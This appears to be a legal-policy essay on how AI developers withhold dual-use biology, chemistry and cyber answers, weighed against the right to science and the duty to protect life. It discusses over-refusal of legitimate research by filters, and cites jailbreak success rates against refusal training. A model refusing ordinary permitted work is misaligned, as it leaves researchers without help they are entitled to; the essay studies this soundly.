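# The right to science and the right to life when AI models withhold dual-use knowledge

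## What developers withhold and the rule they apply

Large AI models answer questions about nearly every branch of science, but the companies that build them block a small part of those answers. A biology student who asks how influenza viruses spread between people can get a clear account of droplets, surfaces and immunity. Someone who asks for help making an influenza virus more dangerous should get a refusal, and hardly anyone objects to that. The hard cases lie between these two. For example, a vaccine researcher and a person who wants to start an outbreak may both need to know why one strain spreads better than another.

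A dual-use answer serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Developers withhold such answers mainly in biology, chemistry and computer security. In computer security the two uses overlap almost completely, because an engineer repairing a flaw and an intruder exploiting it both have to find it first.

How much an answer matters depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials in which one group works with a model and another works without one. A model gives almost no uplift when it repeats a line from a textbook, but it may give a good deal when it explains the textbook to a beginner and then spots the beginner's mistakes.

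Over-refusal means blocking a harmless or legitimate request, and developers concede that it happens. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about a forthcoming model with unusual hacking ability, OpenAI warned that its safety checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity".

These practices concern models that people use through the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. Where an open-weight model of similar ability exists, another model's refusal may delay an attacker by little more than the time it takes to download the open one.

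### Ways to withhold an answer

The most direct method is to train the model to decline. Once a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on requests paired with approved replies, some of which are refusals. This works on ordinary requests but is less reliable against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5%, which means about one attempt in twelve still succeeded.

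Developers therefore add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them before the user sees a reply. Anthropic (2026) describes the design in an outline from October 2024, when the system was still a plan. Classifiers read the user's prompt and the answer as the model produces it, updating a score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can step in before the answer is complete. Slower programs check the output afterwards; a model that needs little computing power might scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as well.

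A model can also give a partial answer that explains a principle, such as how a class of toxin acts on nerves, but leaves out the quantities and steps someone would need to apply it. This is enough for a student who wants to understand the principle, but a toxicologist who asked about the steps for lab work gets almost none of the information they need.

A fallback passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with filters that work this way. The user still gets a reply, but the worse the second model is at the task, the more the fallback restricts them.

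Verified access, which developers often call "trusted access", means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's 2024 outline has two criteria, a partner's "overall trustworthiness" and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". OpenAI admits security professionals to Astra's advanced functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a life-science model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a counterpart, the Fairwind Program, under trusted access. Verification shifts the test from the question to the person asking it, who must prove their identity and purpose. A well-funded laboratory can probably do this, but an independent researcher, or a student at a university unknown to the developer, may have a good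 purpose and no easy way to prove it.

Most systems combine several safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI uses trained refusal, classifiers and later detection of abuse, and it sets stricter limits for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different replies.

### The published thresholds

Three leading developers tie these measures to capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of what a model could help someone do or could do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but two weeks later it was still using the 2025 wording to classify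 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April, and Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon uses that version's categories.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Fixed point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with catastrophic potential | None stated |
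| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None stated |
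| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Possess the "minimal set of capabilities" needed for a foreseeable path to severe harm | None in the general definition |

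For weapons that already exist, Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person, and neither means a complete beginner. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe different scenarios for new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs that could use the model in place of a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The weapon would have to be capable of causing consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI describes an expert developing something on the level of a new "Class A" agent, its term for the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous group of pathogens. It also includes a case in which a model connected to laboratory equipment does the work without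 human involvement.

The fixed baseline dates in the right-hand column stop a threshold from drifting upwards as models improve. But a model can then cross the threshold while adding little to what a person can already get from a rival's model or an open-weight one, so the threshold no longer measures uplift in the ordinary sense. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do at a later stage, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if equally capable models have few safeguards. Anthropic allows itself a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any risk report in which the argument plays a major part.

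The companies also differ on how bad the harm has to be, and so do two of OpenAI's own documents. Its Preparedness Framework concerns events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet the chemical and biological capability levels are almost word for word the same in both documents.

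Companies differ more on cyber capability. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold; the company leaves risks outside its list to its usage policy and other work. OpenAI released its first model at the High cyber level in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical in September, the first time it had used that designation. Google DeepMind has a critical level for cyber. In April it added "tracked" levels for less extreme risks, which so far cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but not cyber.

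### From a capability to a question

A threshold measures what a model can do, but a refusal applies to one person's question. If evaluators find that a model could guide a chemistry graduate through producing a known weapon, they have learned something about the model's best performance over a long series of exchanges, but nothing about which future questions will be part of such a series.

The developers' frameworks set standards for outcomes that many different filters could meet, and this is mostly deliberate. For its lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind writes that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

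Staff then have to build one of those filters. They choose which topics to cover, label examples as acceptable or not, and train a classifier on the examples. They also decide the score at which it blocks a request, what happens to blocked requests, and whom to exempt. These decisions determine the refusal threshold, which is the level of possible uplift at which the developer begins to block a class of answers. It can be well below the capability threshold that triggered the process.

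A hypothetical example illustrates the choice of how high a question must score before a classifier blocks it. Of a million biology questions, 100 come from people with harmful plans. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful questions and 9,999 legitimate ones. If the developer raises the required score so that the classifier catches 80% and wrongly stops 0.1%, it will block 80 harmful questions and about 1,000 legitimate ones. The change lets through roughly 9,000 more legitimate questions and 15 more harmful ones. Capability thresholds do not settle whether that is a good trade, which depends on what those 15 questions could lead to.

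In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July stayed in force throughout, so the wording of its thresholds was compatible with both the stricter filter and the looser one.

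OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer than the other documents to describing kinds of answer. Its lowest chemical and biological tier covers models that give minimal advantage over public sources or minor help to experts, and its examples include "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". The next tier, equivalent to High, involves expert-like information that a non-specialist would struggle to find, and troubleshooting that works. These tiers treat a list of steps as less worrying than the ability to explain why the steps failed. A filter that sorts questions by topic cannot detect that difference, so it will also block much of the low-tier help.

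Developers must also decide what to do when they are unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule the capability out, though it had no direct evidence that they had it. The company regards a one-off capability test as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of a model than its testers did. Still, a restriction imposed because a capability could not be ruled out has less factual support than one based on a demonstrated danger, and a court would want to know which kind it was reviewing.

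### The two rights and the test for limiting them

The right to science is the right to take part in and benefit from scientific progress. It appears in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), a 1966 UN treaty. The committee that supervises the treaty interpreted this right at length in its General Comment 25 of 2020. The right to life, in Article 6 of the companion treaty on civil and political rights, obliges states not to kill arbitrarily and to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives.

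States may limit the right to science, and lawyers assess a limit in stages. Courts word the stages differently and sometimes merge them, but the common version has five. A hypothetical ban on pseudoephedrine shows how they work. The drug is a decongestant in ordinary cold tablets, and illegal laboratories use it to make methamphetamine. In this example, a government bans all sales to the public, and patients challenge the ban.

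The judge first looks for a legal basis. Article 4 of the ICESCR permits only limits "determined by law", so the limit must rest on a published rule that is clear enough for pharmacists and patients to know how it applies to them. A minister's telephone call to the pharmacy chains would not meet this requirement. AI refusals may not meet it either, since Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary. How far human rights law binds a private company is a separate question.

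The next requirement is a legitimate aim, a purpose for which human rights law allows a right to be limited. Reducing deaths from methamphetamine qualifies, but protecting the sales of a competing cold remedy does not, even if the government calls the ban a public health measure.

A restriction is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. The government need not show that the ban would end the drug trade, only that it would help reduce it. But if the laboratories already buy their ingredient in bulk from abroad, removing it from pharmacies may not help. Refusals by a commercial AI system may likewise not help if people can get the same knowledge from open-weight models.

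Then the judge turns to necessity, the requirement that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well. Pharmacies could keep the tablets behind the counter, ask for identification and cap how much each customer buys, as those in the United States do. If that would keep as much pseudoephedrine out of the laboratories as the ban, the ban fails. A milder rule that works only half as well does not defeat the ban at this stage, even if it is much easier on people with colds.

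For AI models, the necessity test applies mainly to the choices that lead from the capability threshold to the refusal. A judge could accept Anthropic's threshold for known weapons in full and still find it unnecessary to block a virologist's routine question, because a partial answer or verified access would have protected the public equally well. The developer could reply that attackers forge credentials or combine harmless-looking partial answers, but it would need evidence for these factual claims.

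The last requirement is proportionality in the strict sense, which means that the burden of a restriction must not outweigh its benefit. A judge can strike down the ban on this ground even if nothing milder would work as well. The judge might well do so if the ban closed two small laboratories and left several million people without an effective remedy every winter, but probably not if it prevented hundreds of deaths a year. The same weighing is harder for a filter on biology questions, because the burden is a large number of small losses that few people record, such as delayed experiments and abandoned questions, and the benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

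## What the right to science and academic freedom protect

A researcher's delayed experiment counts in that weighing only if the researcher had some claim to the blocked answer. That claim may come from the right to science, academic freedom, or the right to seek and receive information. These protections have different holders, and states may limit them for different reasons.

### The treaty text and the argument behind it

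In Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), states recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" (paragraph 1(b)), agree to take steps to conserve, develop and spread science (paragraph 2), and undertake to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research" (paragraph 3). More than 170 states have ratified the treaty. The United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, has signed but not ratified it. Porsdam Mann, Donders and Porsdam (2021), in *The Right to Science in Practice*, argue that signature alone obliges a country not to violate the right, because a signatory may not defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Only states that have ratified the treaty must also protect people from interference by others and provide resources.

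The right first entered UN law in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, soon after the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* (Kinzelbach, 2024) traces how the drafters responded to the knowledge that science could do terrible harm. The Soviet delegation wanted the declaration to direct science towards progress, democracy and peace. Several delegations liked those aims but feared that governments would use the clause to control scientists. Saudi Arabia's delegate added that it could take generations to tell whether something had contributed to progress. The proposal lost by 25 votes to 10. In November 1948 José Encinas, a delegate from Peru, which had just had a military coup, persuaded the committee to insert the word "freely", and nobody voted against it.

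States rejected a similar proposal from Czechoslovakia when they negotiated the binding treaty in the 1950s. They also disagreed about the word "indispensable". Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, objected that it might let a state respect only as much freedom as research strictly needed, but the word stayed in the treaty.

This history is evidence against reading the right to science as protecting only research that serves approved ends. It is much less useful for deciding how to treat dangerous knowledge. Kinzelbach notes that the treaty's negotiators never discussed how to separate the beneficial results of research from the harmful ones, and the same dual-use answer can lead to both.

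Article 4 requires a limit to rest on law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The drafters left out national security, public order and morals, which appear as grounds for limits in the companion treaty on civil and political rights. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think the word "solely" may exclude those grounds, though they concede that security can be part of general welfare. Whether it does hardly matters in biology, since preventing mass death promotes general welfare on any reading. It could matter in computer security, where a government might want to suppress knowledge of a software flaw because its own spies are using it.

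### What General Comment 25 adds

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which supervises the treaty, said almost nothing about research freedom for decades before it adopted *General comment No. 25* in 2020.

In paragraph 8, the Committee says that "benefits" include products such as vaccines and fertilisers, "scientific knowledge and information directly deriving from scientific activity", and the role of science in forming critical citizens. Some earlier scholars, relying on the drafting records, had taken the word to mean only material goods. On that reading, Article 15(1)(b) would protect access to a medicine or a machine but not to an explanation.

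Paragraph 10 extends the right to doing science as well as enjoying its results. This includes research by ordinary people, or "citizen science", which states should actively support. Paragraph 13 lists what freedom of research must at least cover: independent judgment, the choice of aims and methods, cooperation across borders, sharing data with policymakers and the public where possible, and the right to leave a project on grounds of conscience. Under paragraph 50, scientists may in principle publish their results, and any restriction must satisfy Article 4. Years before the Committee wrote this, the Dutch courts had considered such a restriction in a dispute over papers on H5N1 bird flu.

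In paragraph 21, the Committee says that where several measures are "reasonably capable" of achieving a legitimate aim, the state must choose the one that least restricts economic, social and cultural rights, and the burdens of that measure should not outweigh its benefits. This is arguably stricter than the usual necessity test, under which a milder measure counts only if it works as well as the restriction. If verified access would stop nearly as much misuse as a complete block on virology questions, the block might pass the usual test but could well fail the Committee's.

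A limit must also respect the core duties listed in paragraph 52. States must carry out these duties as a priority. They include eliminating laws, policies and practices that "unjustifiably limit access" to scientific information, and removing limits on research that conflict with Article 4. A court would have to decide whether a limit was justified before it could find a breach of either duty. A more concrete core duty is to ensure that people have the basic education and skills they need to understand and apply scientific knowledge. A filter broad enough to disrupt school biology could conflict with that duty.

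Under paragraph 22, a state may restrict applications of science to keep products safe and the research process to protect human subjects. But a limit on the *content* of research "implies a strict burden of justification". The Committee doesn't say what evidence would meet this burden. At a minimum, the state has to show why the limit is needed, rather than the researcher having to show that the work is harmless.

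Paragraph 68, on controlled drugs, is the closest thing to a worked example. International conventions classify certain substances as harmful and without medical value, which impairs research on them. The Committee objects that some classifications had too little scientific support, and it cites evidence that cannabis helps with certain epilepsies. It treats a research ban as a limit that must satisfy Article 4, and it asks states to revise their policies regularly. A state that ordered developers to block a whole field of biology would presumably face the same demands, so it would need evidence for blocking that field and would have to review the order as the evidence changed.

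Precaution is the least settled part. Under the precautionary principle in paragraph 56, a state should act to avoid or reduce unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty that it will occur. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life and harm that is serious and effectively irreversible, so an engineered pandemic plainly qualifies. But in paragraph 57 the Committee calls the use of precaution against research itself "sometimes controversial". It says that only Article 4 can justify limits on research freedom, whereas precaution applies more broadly to the use of scientific results. In controversial cases, it wants the risks made public so that society can decide whether to accept them.

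The paragraph leaves open whether a merely possible catastrophe can count as a reason within the Article 4 test. It probably can, because proportionality compares the likely effects of a measure, and these include a small chance of an enormous loss. But the Committee seems to rule out treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason by itself. OpenAI's practice of assuming that a model has a dangerous capability until tests rule it out would therefore need further support if a state used it to justify a legal limit on research.

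### Whether an AI answer falls under the right

Suppose a microbiologist asks a model why her cell cultures keep dying. The model summarises published findings on what such cells need and then suggests what may have gone wrong in her incubator.

The summary is scientific knowledge in the sense of paragraph 8. The Committee counts knowledge as science if it rests on critical inquiry and is open to testing, and sets no condition on who or what passes it on. The suggestion about the incubator is a less clear case because nobody has tested it yet, but it is a hypothesis, and the Committee's definition covers the process of science as well as its results. The legal scholar Besson likewise defines science as any body of knowledge, "applied or not", together with the practices that produce it. An invented finding would be neither part of the process of science nor one of its results. A belief that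 the microbiologist held only because it came from the machine would not qualify either, since the Committee excludes knowledge that rests solely on authority.

Computer security fits the Committee's definition of science awkwardly. Anyone with the right software can test whether a program has a particular flaw, but the flaw is a fact about one product. The definition, which the Committee takes from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, refers to phenomena "occurring in nature and society". A general method for finding flaws is more clearly science than a report that a certain router has one.

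An AI model is itself an application of science. The Committee includes information technology among applications in paragraph 7 and discusses artificial intelligence by name in paragraph 73. States should ensure equal access to applications, particularly those people need to enjoy other rights, and they have a core duty to ensure access to those critical for health. A vaccine team therefore has a stronger claim than a novelist who wants a plausible plot. Still, someone who can use a model for nearly everything has access to the application, so a complaint about a blocked answer is about access to knowledge.

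A developer could reply that the answer is neither, just a service. A right to the benefits of science doesn't entitle anyone to a private tutor, and if the same facts are in a library, a user who is refused loses little more than convenience. This argument is persuasive for textbook facts but much less so for troubleshooting, because the microbiologist can't find out from a library what went wrong in her incubator. The argument also weakens the case for refusing. If a researcher could get the same help from a library, so could an attacker, and the refusal would prevent very little. Refusals prevent the most misuse when the help is hard to get elsewhere, which is also when they burden legitimate users most.

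Instructions for a weapon might fall outside the right to science, because the treaty protects the "benefits" of "progress" and the Committee links progress to human well-being in paragraph 6. But this argument can't exclude dual-use answers, which by definition also serve legitimate work. If a state could exclude them by calling them harmful, it would not have to meet the conditions of Article 4, the limitation clause, in the cases where they matter most.

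How a court classified the refusal would affect the outcome. A government that required AI filters would describe them as product safety measures, an area where the Committee accepts limits more readily and gives precaution more weight. A virologist would describe the same filters as limits on the content of research, which are subject to the strict burden. Her argument is a good one, because the filters sort questions by subject. The government can answer that her research is still lawful and that she has lost only one tool, but this answer is weaker in fields that depend more on AI models.

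### Amateurs and professionals

Arguing for the right in the 1940s, the French delegate René Cassin accepted that people could not all play an equal part in scientific progress but insisted that all should share in its benefits. The Committee now goes further, rejecting in paragraph 9 any rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that merely receives the results.

Scholars agree that the right to science doesn't depend on credentials. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that nobody has more or less of it because of education or income. In *Considering the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress*, Bidault (2021) says that everyone can aspire to be a researcher in their own sphere of interest without having to become a high-level scientist.

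So an amateur has the same right to science as a professor, but that right does not necessarily entitle both to the same answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also point out that much of science requires specialised knowledge and equipment, so even trained scientists cannot take part in most of it. A state can take account of such differences when they affect risk. A university laboratory may have containment equipment and a biosafety committee, while somebody working in a garage usually has neither. That is a reason to treat their requests for certain procedures differently, but not to refuse the amateur an explanation that carries the same risk whoever reads it.

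If a state required or endorsed a verified-access scheme, the scheme could accept a university email address as evidence of identity and oversight, but it should also let independent researchers demonstrate both in other ways. The Committee's list of prohibited grounds of discrimination includes national origin, poverty and "any other relevant status". A scheme that recognised only well-known institutions could exclude most researchers in poorer countries even if it never mentioned nationality. In paragraph 79, the Committee asks wealthy states to help narrow that gap between countries.

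### Academic freedom and the right to information

Academic freedom has been a working legal idea for longer than the right to science, but it has less basis in the text of the ICESCR. Article 13 protects education but does not mention academic freedom. In its General Comment 13 of 1999, the Committee interpreted the article to include it, reasoning that people cannot enjoy the right to education unless staff and students have academic freedom. This freedom allows staff and students, individually or together, to pursue, develop and pass on knowledge through research, teaching, study and discussion.

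UNESCO's 2017 Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, which is not binding, covers people responsible for and engaged in research and development wherever they work, including a company chemist with no university post. The Committee drew on the recommendation for its definition of science and part of its list of research freedoms.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". The EU's Court of Justice relied on this article in a 2020 judgment against Hungarian rules that had pushed the Central European University out of Budapest. The court recognised that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individual scholars. The Charter binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law, so it would apply to an EU rule that made developers block certain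 answers, but probably not to a policy that a company adopted on its own.

Recent UN reports have recognised more people as holders of these rights. In 2020 David Kaye, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, extended academic freedom to people who seek and share knowledge in their own pursuits, outside any academic community. In 2024 Farida Shaheed, the Special Rapporteur on education, divided academic freedom into teaching, debate, research and the sharing of results. In another UN report that year, Alexandra Xanthaki, who covers cultural rights, based access to science and participation in it on the Universal Declaration and Article 15, neither of which requires an affiliation. On Kaye's reading, nearly the same people hold academic freedom and the right to science, whereas on the more traditional reading amateurs must rely on the right to science.

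Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects everyone's right to seek and receive information of all kinds. Nobody has to show that an answer is scientific, which avoids the difficulty about the router. The permitted grounds for limits are wider and include national security and public health. But the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the treaty, expects a state to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. A government could probably show this for working instructions to make a nerve agent, but it would struggle to do so for a general explanation of how nerve agents act on the body.

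However, Article 19 mainly bars governments from interfering with communication between a willing speaker and a willing listener, and a developer that trains its model to decline is not a willing speaker. The user's claim would be much stronger if a state had ordered the refusal.

| Protection | Who holds it | What it covers | Grounds for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to science, ICESCR Article 15(1)(b) | Everyone | Scientific knowledge, its applications and taking part in science | General welfare in a democratic society |
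| Freedom of research, ICESCR Article 15(3) | Anyone who does research, including amateurs on the Committee's reading | Aims, methods, cooperation and publication | General welfare, with a strict burden for limits on content |
| Academic freedom, ICESCR Article 13 | Staff and students | Research, teaching, study and discussion | General welfare in a democratic society |
| Academic freedom, EU Charter Article 13 | Scholars and their institutions | Research and teaching | General interests that the EU recognises, or the rights of others |
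| Right to information, ICCPR Article 19 | Everyone | Information and ideas of all kinds | Others' rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals |

People who withhold knowledge can also invoke these freedoms. Kinzelbach argues that the freedom to share scientific results includes the freedom not to share them, unless silence would severely harm other people's human rights. Her example of such harm is withholding a new vaccine during a lethal pandemic. A company's scientists could rely on this argument to withhold an unpublished discovery. The argument is weaker for a model that declines to explain other people's published work, since those results are not the company's to withhold. Whether a company owes users anything under these treaties is a separate question. In paragraph 43, the Committee places the duty on states, which must stop any person or entity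 from interfering with the right, for instance by preventing access to knowledge.

### How scholars would apply the limits

Porsdam Mann and colleagues derive a four-stage test from the treaty. An official would first ask whether a benefit or application of science is at stake. If so, the official would decide whether the measure is an ordinary limitation, which restricts the right for the sake of other people's rights or interests, or a retrogressive measure, which lowers a level of enjoyment that people already had. The Committee presumes strongly against retrogressive measures. Releasing a new model with filters takes away nothing people already had, but a state that made developers withdraw answers researchers had been using for years would face the presumption.

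At the third stage, the official applies Article 4 and discards any option that breaches core duties, discriminates or restricts more than it needs to. The last stage is unusual because the state must choose the remaining option that does most for the general welfare, whereas the Committee's test lets it adopt any measure that passes. The authors admit that the requirement to choose the best option is their own proposal.

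This would make the choice between refusals, fallbacks and verified access harder for a state to justify, since it could no longer defend one of them merely as acceptable. The state would also need to estimate how much each option reduces the chance of an attack, and such estimates are very uncertain. The order of the stages gives some protection against bad estimates, because a discriminatory scheme is ruled out by the third stage however much welfare an official expects from it.

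Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, criticises the Committee for borrowing a cost-benefit approach from other fields of law. Rights exist partly to protect people against the majority, and an official who adds them up and maximises the total removes that protection. She also finds the usual form of precaution circular, because it relies on scientists to certify the risks of science.

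In her own account, the right to science contains a right to protection from the harmful effects of science. States must therefore anticipate both harm and benefit under that right alone, even when it doesn't conflict with the right to life. A state owes precaution while a harm is possible but uncertain, and prevention once science has established it. Both are duties of best effort, which a state breaches if it could have foreseen the harm and acted against it but failed to take reasonable care. Human rights law usually confines these duties to risks that are "real" and "immediate", and one biology question among millions will rarely pose such a risk.

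Besson says these duties mainly concern harm to science itself, although they can also cover harm to life. This limits how far her theory applies to AI refusals, because the harm developers fear is death, which the right to life already covers. Her demand that states look for lost benefits as diligently as they look for risks is more useful. A regulator that counts dangerous answers should also count the research that filters have delayed.

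She would also give the public a say, because the duty to anticipate falls on everyone and neither governments nor scientists may make these decisions alone. She cites citizen juries on genome editing in Britain and Australia and Swiss referendums on research bans. A refusal threshold that a company's staff choose in private falls well short of that standard. A detailed public description of a filter would help people get round it, but a developer could publish how often the filter blocks legitimate questions without revealing how it works.

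In the same journal issue, Donders and Plozza take a position closer to the Committee's. According to Besson's summary, they hold that precaution and due diligence already involve a test of necessity and proportionality. If so, a state can't avoid that test by invoking precaution.

Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, applies the right to generative AI. Drawing on General Comment 25, Yu concludes that the right does more to constrain the technology than to promote it, because the right arose in response to the abuse of science and the Committee calls for regulation and precaution. Yu acknowledges that the right at first appears to call for more AI development, since everyone is entitled to the benefits.

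This does not support withholding answers. Yu takes three harms from the Committee (unemployment, discrimination and the concentration of data in a few companies) and adds autonomous weapons. None of these comes from a user learning too much. Yu also quotes paragraph 21 as a call for regulation, but the Committee says there only that some limits "might be necessary" and then sets conditions for them. The right to science may well constrain how companies build and deploy AI while protecting what people can learn from it.

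All of these arguments rely on a general comment that is not legally binding. In *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann (2024) argue that its influence therefore depends on whether its reasoning is coherent, transparent and faithful to the accepted rules for interpreting treaties. They judge that it mostly builds on earlier ideas, which helps its legitimacy, but that it falls short of a comprehensive interpretation and leaves the details to states and courts. Besson is more pessimistic, because states have hardly applied the right and UN bodies have had little practice to build on. The Committee itself complains in paragraph 2 that science is among the areas to which states give least attention in their reports. The Committee also requires science to be falsifiable, a criterion that philosophers dispute and that, read literally, would exclude mathematics and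 with it much of cryptography.

The paragraphs that matter for AI refusals differ in how much legal support they have. Paragraph 21 largely restates a proportionality test that courts and treaty bodies use across human rights law, so a state would struggle to reject it. The strict burden for limits on research content rests on the promise in Article 15(3) to respect research freedom, and on the drafters' refusal to let governments choose the purposes of science. The text of Article 4 contains no such burden, so a government that wanted to restrict what AI models may explain about viruses would probably first challenge the paragraph that sets it.

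## The duty to protect life and who must respect these rights

A government that wanted to restrict what AI models explain about viruses would probably cite its duty to protect life. That duty has its own conditions, and it falls on states, whereas companies have so far decided most of what the models withhold.

### What states must do to protect life

Article 6 of the ICCPR, the treaty on civil and political rights, forbids states to take life arbitrarily and requires them to protect the right to life by law. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) is the fullest official interpretation. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has ratified the ICCPR but not the ICESCR, so it has a firm treaty duty towards life and a much weaker one towards science.

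The Committee distinguishes a duty to respect life from a duty to protect it. A state respects life if its own police and soldiers do not kill arbitrarily. To protect life, it must also pass laws or take other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats" (paragraph 18), including those from people it does not control. The examples in paragraph 21 include terrorist groups and the spread of lethal weapons to unauthorised people. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies.

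No state can prevent every killing, so the Committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not place "disproportionate burdens" on the state. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. *Look before you leap* (Donders and Plozza, 2023) lists the factors to be weighed: a foreseeable risk, a legally protected interest, and competing interests such as other people's rights. The more severe and predictable the harm, and the more control the state has, the more it must do.

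Paragraph 22 extends the duty to corporate activities that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad. If a model running in California helped somebody plan an attack in Nairobi, the United States could not defend itself simply by saying that the victims were Kenyan. It would probably argue that the effect was indirect, because the attacker's own decision came between the model's answer and the deaths.

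### The European tests

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, has developed more exact tests. Its leading case began in 1988, when a London teacher obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored months of warnings. The court ruled in 1998 that the police had to act only if they knew or should have known that a criminal posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more particular people, as quoted in Global Health Rights' *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The family lost because the court found no point at which the police should have recognised such a risk.

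The court set a demanding test because human conduct is unpredictable and the police must make choices about priorities and resources (Police Human Rights Resources, *Osman v. The United Kingdom*). Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022), a barristers' note on English cases, quotes the judge Lord Phillips, who called the degree of risk in Osman "very high". Later rulings have been less strict. In Rabone v Pennine Care (2012), the UK Supreme Court found a real and immediate risk to a psychiatric patient, although an expert estimated that her chance of suicide was about 5% on the day the hospital let her go home.

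The risk from a single biology question is far below that figure. In the earlier hypothetical, 100 questions in a million (0.01%) came from people with harmful plans, and most of those people would fail. The position changes if a user describes a plan and a target and the developer tells the police, even if the police don't know the victims' names. In Tagayeva v Russia (2017), on the Beslan school siege, the court held Russia responsible because its officials had advance warning of an attack on a school in the area and did too little to stop it.

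The court's cases on dangerous activities are more relevant to AI models. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby houses, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004), the court held that a state must regulate any activity, public or private, that may endanger life, and above all industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. The rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and require those in charge to take practical precautions. The court also stressed the public's right to information about the danger.

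A state could treat a frontier AI model as a dangerous activity in this sense. But the tip was a known hazard in one place, with people living beside it. Gas can also explode without anyone intending it to, while a model's answer causes harm only if someone uses it to do harm.

### Whether a small, diffuse risk is enough

The UN Committee's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" sets no minimum probability. An AI-assisted biological attack is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, since the leading developers publish thresholds for that event. Under Donders and Plozza's factors, the scale of a possible catastrophe can also partly offset its low probability. A state that had never considered the risk would therefore struggle to show due diligence.

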